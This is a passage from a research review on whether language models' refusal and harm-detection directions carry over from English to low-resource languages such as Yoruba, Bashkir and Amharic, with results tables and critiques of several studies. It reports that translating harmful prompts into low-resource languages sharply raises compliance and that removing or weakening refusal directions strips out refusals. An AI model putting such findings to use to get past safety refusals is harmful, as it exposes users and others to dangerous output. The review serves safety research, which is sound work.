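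A second language is a copy of English rotated by 90 degrees, which puts its harmful prompts at (−0.2, 1) and (0.2, 1). In a third language, every prompt's first coordinate is 1.5 lower than in English, so the harmful prompts score −0.5 and the harmless ones −2.5. In a fourth, all coordinates shrink to a tenth of their English values, and noise then moves each first coordinate up or down by 0.15. Its harmful prompts score 0.25 and −0.05, and its harmless ones score 0.05 and −0.25.

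| Measure | English | Rotated | Shifted | Shrunk, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the English direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First principal angle with English | 0° | 90° | 0° | 0° |
| Retained component | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Silhouette score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| AUC along the English direction | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average score of harmful prompts | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
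| Harmful prompts refused | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The cosine and the principal angle detect only the rotation, and the silhouette score detects only the noisy shrinkage. The retained component and AUC detect both. None of these measures detects the shift, even though the shifted language is the only one with no refusals. Detecting a shift requires the scores themselves and a rough estimate of the score at which refusal starts.

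The shift is also the failure best supported by evidence from real models. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages in all three of their models, although the AUC stayed above 0.85 in most languages.

Shrinkage alone would cause no failure here, because the harmful prompts would score 0.1 and the model would still refuse them. The noise causes the failure. In a real model, noise affects thousands of numbers at once, which can distort two of the measures.

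First, noise can make a weak signal look like a rotation. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 affects each of 4,096 numbers, and researchers estimate the fourth language's direction from 128 prompts of each kind. The true difference between the averages has length 0.2, but the noise adds a random difference of length about 1.2. The estimated direction would have a cosine of about 0.16 with the English one, even though the true directions are parallel.

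Second, the silhouette score can be close to zero when harm is easy to detect. With the same noise in English, two harmful prompts would be about 13.6 apart, and a harmful and a harmless prompt about 13.7 apart. The silhouette score would be about 0.01, but the harmfulness scores would still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because noise in other directions does not affect them.

### Fourteen languages

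Wang and colleagues translated English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate and tested 572 harmful prompts in each. The table covers the five languages for which they report both compliance rates and silhouette scores.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
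| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

The refusal directions of different languages were nearly parallel. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance in the other languages, and weakening it increased compliance. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. Strengthening had less effect in Yoruba. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

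If the directions are parallel, something else must explain the uneven refusals. Wang and colleagues point to weaker separation outside English, and English does have the highest silhouette score in all three models, but weaker separation doesn't explain the results for Yoruba. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German, yet its compliance rate is about 24 times as high in Llama and five times as high in Qwen. A shift could produce this pattern, since it lowers the harmfulness scores without bringing the two groups closer.

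The directions may also be nearly parallel partly because of how the researchers chose their prompts. Before estimating each direction, they removed the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. This makes sense for studying refusal, but it means that the Yoruba direction comes from the minority of harmful prompts on which safety training had worked. Typical harmful prompts in Yoruba may differ from harmless ones along a different direction.

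### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Anastasiia Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated this work in one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three more languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian.

| Language | Compliance rate | Silhouette score | 95% interval for silhouette score |
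|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | 0.345–0.377 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 0.155–0.195 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | not given |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 0.061–0.082 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 0.045–0.061 |

Across these five languages, compliance rises as separation weakens, except that Tajik and Bashkir are in reverse order. Yoruba does not look well separated here, although its silhouette score was 0.29 in the smaller Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested. The English scores in the two models were similar. A silhouette score from one model is therefore a poor predictor of the score in another, even within the same family.

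Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01. Cosines between random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.014, so the Bashkir direction was no closer to the English one than a random direction would be.

This could mean that harm is represented in a different direction in Bashkir, or that the signal was too weak to measure. If Ivanova removed unrefused prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, few Bashkir prompts would have been left, which would make the estimate even noisier.

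The Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25. Measuring only at layer 30 could therefore miss a signal present at other layers. But these peaks are the highest values from a search over every layer and five token positions, so they are partly due to chance and need to be confirmed on new prompts.

Ivanova also tested how weakening each language's direction affected refusals in the others. Weakening the English direction removed at least 80% of existing refusals in every language, while weakening the Bashkir direction removed about 1% of those in English and 26% of those in Belarusian. In Bashkir itself, weakening the Bashkir direction raised the refusal rate from 12% to 28%, so that direction does not measure a tendency to refuse.

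Weakening the Tajik direction removed 30% of the refusals in English and 63% of those in Belarusian. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the Tajik direction, like the Bashkir one, doesn't reliably affect refusals in any language. By comparison, weakening the Belarusian direction removed 56% of the refusals in Tajik, but that figure is imprecise because the model refused only 8% of the Tajik prompts to begin with.

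Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance in the poorly protected languages, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Compliance in Belarusian fell to 1%. So the English direction affects refusals in Bashkir even though harmful Bashkir prompts don't differ from harmless ones along it at layer 30. Lower compliance doesn't by itself show that the model recognises harm better, since strengthening a refusal direction can also make it refuse harmless requests.

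### Evidence from other languages and measures

Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct the translations of their prompts into four African languages. The table shows the cosine with the English direction at layer 16, using these corrected translations.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Hausa | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
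| Twi | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Swahili in Llama is the only clear case of a shared direction. Its retained component is 27%, so its difference vector is about 59% as long as the English one. Its prompts also have negative raw scores along the English direction. This looks like the shifted language in the example, which has the right direction but low scores.

The negative cosines suggest that the chance baseline, which assumes all directions are equally likely, is too narrow. Under that baseline, the −0.15 for Swahili in Mistral is more than nine standard deviations below zero, which would mean that harmful Swahili prompts lean towards the harmless side of English. It seems more likely that real hidden states produce cosines of this size for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a difference in topic between the two sets of prompts. If so, the 0.14 for Twi is not good evidence of a shared direction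 either.

These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. A negative cosine means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, which would normally give an AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for all their low-resource languages, including Amharic and Swahili, in Llama and Qwen2.5 models of similar size. They used different prompts and layers, and a direction pooled from ten languages. Any of these could explain the disagreement, and a single cosine should not be used to decide whether a language shares the English harm signal.

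Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts in 18 languages, built subspaces from them, and measured the principal angles from English. High-resource languages such as Spanish and Chinese were 40° to 65° from English, and the lowest-resource languages, including Yoruba, Zulu and Guarani, were at about 85° to 90°. Wang and colleagues measured something different, so these angles do not necessarily contradict the nearly parallel directions they found. With thousands of dimensions and at most 770 prompts per language, many different classifiers can separate the two groups perfectly, so even two classifiers trained on different English prompts might be at a large angle to each other. The rise in the angle from high-resource to low-resource languages is therefore more informative than its absolute size.

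Using English as the reference may hide some of the features that other languages share. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the five features in each language that best predicted harmful answers. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between Arabic and Russian was 0.52, while the overlap between English and any other language was at most 0.13. English was also the most isolated of the eight languages in the late layers of Llama and Gemma. These numbers are coarse because, with only five features per language, a single shared feature gives an overlap of 0.11.

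Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that languages in Llama and Gemma shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but that these features predicted harmful answers best in the late layers. The layers where languages seem most similar may therefore be the wrong place to look for differences in safety.

### How far a universal direction holds

One part of the claim of a universal refusal direction is that changing the strength of the English direction changes refusals in other languages. This has held up well, including in Bashkir and Tajik, although strengthening the direction only partly restores refusals in those two languages.

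The second idea is that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones along the same refusal direction in every language. The evidence supports this for the high-resource languages that Wang and colleagues tested and for Belarusian. The evidence is much weaker for Bashkir, and studies disagree about Amharic and Swahili. This idea matters more for forecasting than the first, because a shared refusal mechanism only works if harmful prompts activate it.

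Ivanova's results come from a single model, and refusal rates in low-resource languages vary widely between models. Aziz and colleagues measured rates of 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.3% for Gemma-2-9B. The results for Bashkir might therefore be quite different in Gemma.

Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native knowledge of the three target languages, and was least confident about Bashkir. A bad translation can make a harmful request vague or meaningless, which would both weaken the separation and make a refusal less likely. Geometry would then appear to predict failures that the translation had caused. Bad translation can't explain everything, though, because Oppong and colleagues also found mostly low cosines with prompts that native speakers had corrected.

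## Harm signals that are missing and harm signals that are not acted on

According to premise 4, refusals are missing where a model represents harm poorly. Geometry can reassure a developer only if models that represent harm well also refuse. Three studies from 2026 came to different conclusions about whether they do. In June, Aziz and colleagues argued that models usually register harm in low-resource languages but don't act on it. In July, Ifebi and colleagues agreed for languages with a moderate amount of text, but found that the harm signal itself fades in some of the smallest languages. In August, Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English signal in four African languages.

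The remedy depends on whether the harm signal is missing or is present but not acted on. A model with no harm signal in a language has to learn more of that language. If the model already has the signal, a developer may be able to restore refusals with a small adjustment.

### Requests the model does not understand

A model may also fail to refuse a harmful request because it hasn't identified the request's goal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Average harm fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, but the models produced more unusable text rather than more refusals.

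It is easy to mistake a model's failure to understand a harmful request for a failure to act on a harm signal. Oppong and colleagues present a Swahili answer from Mistral as a case where the model clearly understood a harmful request and failed only to refuse it, but in a note on that example they record that the model failed to understand one version of the request and had a limited understanding of the other. In another example, Qwen2.5 answered a Twi request in French, explaining that the question seemed to be in Wolof.

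Aziz and colleagues told their judge to label garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals, so a low refusal rate in their results doesn't mean the model gave useful help with the requests it didn't refuse.

### Harm signals that score too low

Aziz and colleagues gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts, then the rate for harmless ones.

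| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5%, 0.4% | 97.9%, 2.0% | 92.7%, 0.4% |
| Swahili | 22.9%, 9.0% | 86.2%, 1.0% | 38.6%, 0.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4%, 5.4% | 72.7%, 14.4% | 9.8%, 7.0% |
| Burmese | 29.5%, 8.4% | 54.9%, 3.8% | 40.2%, 8.0% |
| Khmer | 31.1%, 7.0% | 74.3%, 5.4% | 44.8%, 5.2% |
| Sinhala | 41.4%, 11.6% | 67.0%, 5.8% | 40.9%, 4.8% |
| Yoruba | 43.5%, 39.8% | 66.6%, 30.4% | 20.8%, 9.8% |

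In most cells, the model refuses far more harmful prompts than harmless ones, so it must still distinguish them to some extent. The exceptions are Qwen in Amharic and Yoruba, where refusals hardly depend on whether the prompt is harmful. Qwen's refusals are more selective in Swahili than in Yoruba, although its refusal rate is lower in Swahili (22.9%, compared with 43.5%).

The models' hidden states also differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The direction pooled from high-resource languages separated the two with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model seldom refused. Removing this direction at a middle layer reduced the refusal rate for harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

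The likely problem is that the scores of harmful prompts shift downward in low-resource languages, which AUC can't detect. Artificially raising the scores led to more refusals, and prompts in low-resource languages needed a larger increase to reach their highest refusal rate.

Wang and colleagues blamed weak separation, but some of their results also fit this account. In their plots, the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones that it refused. Low scores would produce this pattern, but so would weak separation. When the researchers shifted the hidden states of the answered prompts by the average difference between answered and refused harmful prompts, the models refused nearly all of these prompts.

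### Recalibrating with 32 examples

If harmful prompts are separable but score too low, a threshold suited to the language should restore many refusals. Aziz and colleagues tested this without changing the model's parameters.

1. At one middle layer, they compute a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language. They combine these into ten directions and reduce every hidden state to its ten scores.
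2. They train a classifier on these scores, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language and 32 of each from the target language. They use the same data to set the threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful.
3. If the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, they add the pooled harmfulness direction to its hidden state. If it labels the prompt harmless, they remove that direction.

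They add the distance between the lower quartile of the harmless scores and the upper quartile of the harmful scores in high-resource languages. They don't adjust it for each target language.

The researchers measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. They compared their method with two earlier methods of changing hidden states, CAST and AdaSteer, adapted to use the same data. The table averages the results over three models and six low-resource languages.

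| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Recalibration, no target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Recalibration, 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, 32 examples per class | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, 32 examples per class | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

Recalibration raised selectivity by 20.5 points over the unmodified models, to 54.5. Comparing it with CAST (33.6) and AdaSteer (6.8) overstates the gain. CAST did no better than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer did much worse because it refused over half of the harmless prompts. About half of the 20.5 points needed no examples from the target language, but Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without them and rose to 41.5 with them.

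The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. The classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse. For Qwen, it had recognised the harm in 67.8% of such prompts, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts as harmful, but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Some of the other answers may have been gibberish, which the judge would have labelled a non-refusal. Oppong and colleagues found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5's output.

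This experiment is good evidence that models can refuse selectively in low-resource languages, and that their hidden states contain enough information to trigger those refusals for these prompts. It is weaker evidence that this information is about harm.

### When harmless prompts resemble harmful ones

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and their harmful prompts from other collections, so the two sets differ in more than harmfulness. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that prompt length alone separated a similar pair of collections with an AUC of 0.688.

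They therefore repeated the test with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, and contrasting requests that are harmful. In one place the paper describes both halves as safe, presumably by mistake. For each collection, they trained a classifier on English hidden states and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The table gives AUCs for some of these languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with harmless prompts that sound harmful.

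| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000, 0.997 | 1.000, 0.998 |
| French | 1.000, 0.993 | 0.989, 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000, 0.931 | 0.999, 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998, 0.791 | 0.977, 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991, 0.786 | 0.983, 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977, 0.561 | 0.912, 0.547 |

Harm detection looks almost as good in Amharic as in English when the harmless prompts are unrelated to the harmful ones, but the English classifier is close to guessing in Amharic when they sound similar. So a high AUC on easy prompts can't establish that a model represents harm well in a low-resource language.

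Balani and Panda conclude that the harm representation itself degrades. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never trained a classifier on Amharic or Swahili. The harm signal could be strong in those languages but lie along a different direction. They also chose the layer that worked best for English, and the Bashkir results in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* suggest that this layer may be the wrong one for other languages.

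Translation is also a problem because much of XSTest depends on English words with two meanings, and a literal translation of "kill a process" may describe a real killing. Balani and Panda checked their translations by translating them back into English, which could restore the original wording and hide the error. They found that Telugu lost 0.208 in Qwen while Vietnamese lost only 0.019, although their back-translation scores were similar. This is evidence against general translation quality as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out errors with ambiguous words.

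Splitting words into many tokens may explain part of the loss. Qwen's tokeniser uses about eight tokens per English word for Telugu and five for Amharic, but it also uses about five for Hindi, where the loss was only 0.069. Once the researchers controlled for translation quality and fragmentation, the amount of text available for a language no longer had a statistically significant effect, though with nine languages the test had little power to detect one.

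Easy test prompts can also give misleading results in English. Schwarz (*The Entanglement Wall*, 2026) trained classifiers on broad collections of prompts and tested them on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic. The AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. In one Llama model, the original threshold would have blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a classifier for Gemma-3-4B that was 99.6% accurate on prompts like its training data but 34.2% accurate on a new set of harmful prompts. The 12.7% of harmless prompts refused after recalibration may therefore be a poor estimate of how often the method would block legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

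### Where the signal itself fades

Ifebi and colleagues' experiment avoids some of these problems. They used matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each of the 18 languages had its own classifier, so a classifier could succeed even if harm lay along a different direction in its language than in English. They sorted the languages into four tiers by amount of training text.

In the upper three tiers, the classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all three models. In the lowest tier, the classifiers for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance in the late layers. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely at every layer. These languages are the best candidates for a missing harm signal. With plain translations, Llama complied with about 8% of harmful prompts in the top tier, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

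The pairs are still easier than XSTest. In one pair, a letter "inciting violence" becomes a letter "encouraging peace", so recognising a single violent word may be enough to tell the two apart. An AUC of 0.85 on such pairs doesn't show that a model can distinguish an attack from a lesson on preventing one.

The angle between a language's harm subspace and the English one also widened from the top tier to the lowest, where it was almost a right angle. In the third tier, the classifiers still worked well even though the harm subspace matched the English one less closely. This suggests that as the amount of text in a language decreases, its harm signal first diverges from the English one and only later disappears.

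### Why Oppong and colleagues found so little of the English signal

Oppong and colleagues measured the retained component, which is the share of the English harm signal that reappears in another language. It was between −7.7% and 8.6% in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama. This seems to contradict the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found for Amharic and Swahili.

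The choice of harmless prompts probably explains much of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues took the English harmless prompts from a safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and those for the remaining languages from other instruction datasets. Each language's difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore includes a difference between datasets, which varies by language.

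Suppose harm contributes a difference of length 2 along the same direction in English and Hausa. The English datasets also differ by 3 along a second direction, and the Hausa datasets by 4 along a third, with all three directions at right angles. The English difference is then (2, 3, 0) and the Hausa difference is (2, 0, 4). Their cosine is 4/(√13 × √20), or about 0.25, and the retained component is 4/13, or about 31%, even though the harm signal is identical in both languages. If scores along the direction of the English difference are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, the AUC for Hausa is still above 0.99.

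Aziz and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their method makes the harm signals of different languages look more alike than they are. They used translations of the same prompts in every language, so any difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless sets also appears in every language and adds to the measured overlap. The true overlap with English probably lies between the two studies' results.

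The pooled direction and the choice of layer could also matter. Pooling averages out features specific to English, and in Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one. Aziz and colleagues also measured Llama at layer 10, where the direction affected refusals most, while Oppong and colleagues reported results for layer 16 in every model.

The measures give conflicting results even within Oppong and colleagues' study. In Mistral, a classifier trained on English gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of being unsafe, although the cosine between the Swahili and English directions was negative.

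### Literal and localised prompts

Refusals might also fail because a request uses local idioms or references that safety training never covered. Oppong and colleagues tested this with two versions of each harmful prompt. Native speakers first corrected a machine translation, then rewrote it the way people in their community would say it.

Localised prompts had a lower retained component than literal ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of language and model. The effect was small because literal prompts had already lost more than 90% of the English component in nearly every case. The largest drop was 3.2 percentage points, from 1.0% to −2.2%, for Hausa in Qwen2.5.

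The two versions also pointed in almost the same direction from the harmless prompts, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the two versions' meanings similarly. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, which pushes the cosine up. If the datasets differ by 10 along one direction, and each version adds a length of 1 along its own perpendicular direction, the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, even though the versions have nothing else in common.

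Behaviour also changed little. The average probability that a model would begin its response with one of a set of standard refusal phrases was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. These figures don't measure how often the models refused, because a model can refuse in other words, and the paper gives no English figure for comparison. Still, localisation seems to have made little difference in languages where refusals were already rare.

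### Swahili and Yoruba

Swahili is the clearest exception to the pattern by tier in Ifebi and colleagues' results. In all three models, its harmful and harmless prompts were less well separated than those of the other third-tier languages. With plain translations, Qwen complied with 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts and Aya with 95%, but Llama complied with only 15% of the harmful prompts in Hindi, another third-tier language.

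Part of the anomaly comes from the tier Swahili was assigned to. Ifebi and colleagues grouped Swahili with Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, while Aziz and colleagues classify Swahili as low-resource and Hindi as medium-resource. Under the second classification, we would expect poor protection in Swahili, and the surprising result is that Gemma refused 86.2% of the harmful Swahili prompts.

Llama's results for Swahili are harder to explain. Its retained component for Swahili was by far the highest in Oppong and colleagues' study, but Ifebi and colleagues found almost no difference between harmful and harmless Swahili prompts along the main refusal direction, even though they chose that direction partly to work outside English. They started from the difference between English prompts that the model refused and those it answered, while Oppong and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless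 ones. Llama may therefore represent harm in Swahili in a way that overlaps with English but barely affects refusal. Differences between the two studies' prompts could also explain the discrepancy.

The conflict over Yoruba is more serious. Aziz and colleagues report that harm was detectable well above chance in every low-resource language, but Ifebi and colleagues found it nearly undetectable in Yoruba in the late layers, even with a classifier trained on Yoruba. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement.

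Either the signal may exist in the middle layers, where Aziz and colleagues measured it, and fade before the late ones, or their classifier may have relied on differences in topic or length that the matched pairs remove. The second explanation fits Qwen's behaviour better, since Qwen refused harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts at nearly the same rate. Scoring the matched pairs along the pooled direction at the same middle layers would help settle the question.

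### Stronger harm signals without more refusals

Ifebi and colleagues compared harm and refusal signals across languages, measuring the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the formatting tokens after it. If harm signals drive refusals, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. The two were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53), but in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79), languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal.

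These differences are probably too large to be chance. If each correlation covers all 18 languages, Fisher's approximation gives 95% intervals of 0.08 to 0.80 for Qwen, −0.87 to −0.31 for Llama and −0.92 to −0.51 for Aya. The languages aren't fully independent, so the true intervals are wider. The correlations for Llama and Aya may be negative because the size of a signal is a poor measure of its quality. The average harmful and harmless prompts may lie far apart in a language where individual prompts vary even more.

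Ifebi and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. They labelled most as mixed, meaning that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were too weak, and found none where a strong harm signal failed to activate refusal. This seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues, but the result depends on a fixed threshold of 0.95 for the refusal signal. Oppong and colleagues measured the difference between average harmful and harmless English prompts and found a length of about 4 in Llama and 18 in Qwen2.5. Unless Ifebi and colleagues rescaled the signals first, 0.95 is a much stricter threshold in Llama than in Qwen.

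Oppong and colleagues' results also show little connection between the size of the harm signal and refusals. Hausa retained almost none of the English component in any model, but had the highest average probability of a standard refusal phrase, at 3.57% for literal prompts, compared with 0.22% for Swahili. The choice of phrases in each language may explain some of this difference.

### Which measurements detect which failures

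The three studies conflict less once we separate the ways in which a refusal can fail, because each measurement detects only some of them.

| Failure | Measurement that can detect it | Measurement that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the request | Asking it to restate the request | Refusal rate |
| The language has no usable harm signal | AUC of a classifier trained in that language, with similar-sounding harmless prompts | AUC with unrelated harmless prompts |
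| The signal lies along a different direction from English | AUC along the English or pooled direction, compared with the AUC of a classifier trained in the language | Silhouette score |
| The signal has the right direction but scores too low | Average score of harmful prompts, compared with the score at which refusals begin | AUC, cosine and silhouette score |
| A high enough score still produces no refusal | Raising the score and reading the answers | Any measure of the harm signal alone |

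A model can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts well and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. Separation was good in most of the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, yet refusal rates for harmful prompts ranged from 4.4% to 97.9%. If the prompts are well chosen, a high AUC shows that the signal is present, but the scores may still be too low or the model may not act on them.

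Poor separation is more informative than good separation. If a classifier trained in the language can't distinguish harmful prompts from similar harmless ones, the model probably can't refuse selectively either. Researchers should check several layers and tokens before drawing that conclusion. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that evidence of harm can be present at earlier tokens and missing from the last one.

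## Tests of whether geometry predicts safety transfer

A direct test of the whole argument compares a geometric measurement for each language with how much English safety training changes the model's behaviour in that language. The two main studies of this kind trained models to avoid toxic text, such as insults, threats and sexually explicit language, rather than to refuse requests. The first found that geometry predicted the change well. The second found that it did so only for some models, and that the amount of text in a language was usually a better predictor.

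### The first test

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained several models on 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, all in English. As in refusal training, the models learned to make one continuation more likely and the other less likely.

The researchers then gave each model about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, designed to elicit toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity. mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, had a 46.8% chance of writing at least one toxic continuation of a prompt before training and a 3.9% chance afterwards.

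The improvement varied by language, and in mGPT it was smallest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues tested whether alignment with English could explain this. They computed bilingual sentence retrieval accuracy at each layer for 200 of the toxic prompts in every language and averaged the results. They then compared this average with the percentage fall in toxicity, using the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations. The last column of the table gives 95% intervals from Fisher's approximation, assuming 17 languages.

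| Model | Chance of toxic text, before and after | Correlation of retrieval with fall in toxicity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8%, 3.9% | 0.73 | 0.39 to 0.90 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6%, 6.3% | 0.59 | 0.15 to 0.83 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2%, 14.5% | 0.66 | 0.26 to 0.87 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5%, 21.4% | 0.78 | 0.48 to 0.92 |

All four correlations are positive, and none of the intervals includes zero. The interval for mGPT means that retrieval could account for anywhere from 15% to 80% of the variation between languages. The intervals should probably be wider. One of the 17 languages is almost certainly English, which leaves 16 to compare with it. Seven of these are Romance or Germanic languages, and in mGPT they form a single cluster with high retrieval accuracy and large falls in toxicity. If languages from the same branch added no independent information, the sample would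 shrink to about nine, and a correlation of 0.73 would have an interval from 0.13 to 0.94.

The study also falls short of the forecast a developer would want. The prompts used to measure retrieval were themselves toxic, so the result doesn't show that harmless sentences would work as well. The toxicity classifier supports only high- and medium-resource languages, which leaves out the languages with the worst refusal rates.

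Avoiding toxic text may also transfer more easily than refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues point out that earlier research found little transfer of refusals from English, even to Chinese. One possible reason is that a model can become less toxic just by suppressing certain words, whereas to refuse a request it must recognise that the request is harmful and respond differently.

### Neurons shared across languages

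Li and colleagues also looked for the reason that English training works in other languages. Each layer of mGPT contains 8,192 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. When a hidden state x reaches the neuron, the neuron adds

σ(k · x) v

to it, where σ is a function that passes on large positive numbers and reduces negative ones to almost nothing. The number σ(k · x) is the neuron's activation. The value vector makes some words more likely, and the activation determines by how much.

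To find the neurons responsible for toxic text, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic English comments from hidden states. They took the 100 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's vector and kept those whose neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. This left 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons.

Many of the 36 neurons promoted words on a single theme in several languages. For example, one made sexual words more likely in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. At least a dozen promoted words with no recognisable theme. When the researchers lowered the activations of all 36, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Training on English examples also reduced these activations in every language. This is good evidence that mGPT produces toxic text in different languages partly through the same neurons.

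The formula shows why alignment should matter. Suppose a toxic neuron's key vector is (1, 0), and a toxic prompt has the hidden state (2, 0) in English, (1.8, 0.9) in Spanish and (0.4, 1.9) in Korean. The three states are about equally long, but their dot products with the key vector are 2, 1.8 and 0.4. If training in English switches this neuron off, it removes a large push towards toxic words in English and Spanish and a small one in Korean. Any toxic Korean text must come mostly from other neurons, which the training may not have changed.

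Refusals seem to depend on shared neurons in a similar way. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identified the neurons most important for safe behaviour in each language. High-resource languages shared many of these neurons, while low-resource languages shared fewer, both with them and with one another. Amplifying the neurons reduced harmful answers more effectively in languages that used the same ones as English than in languages that relied on others.

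### A second test with more predictors

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the detoxification training on newer models with the same kind of English data. They compared six possible predictors of how much toxicity would fall in each language. Three were the language's similarity to English in family, geography and syntax. The others were its token overlap with English, the average cosine similarity between sentences and their English translations, and the language's share of Common Crawl.

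The table shows rank correlations, which compare the order of the languages rather than the exact values. The signs are the reverse of the paper's, so a positive number means that languages with more of the property had larger falls in toxicity. The last column is a simple average.

| Predictor | Aya 23 | Aya Expanse | Gemma 2 9B, chat | Gemma 2 9B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Average |
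|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
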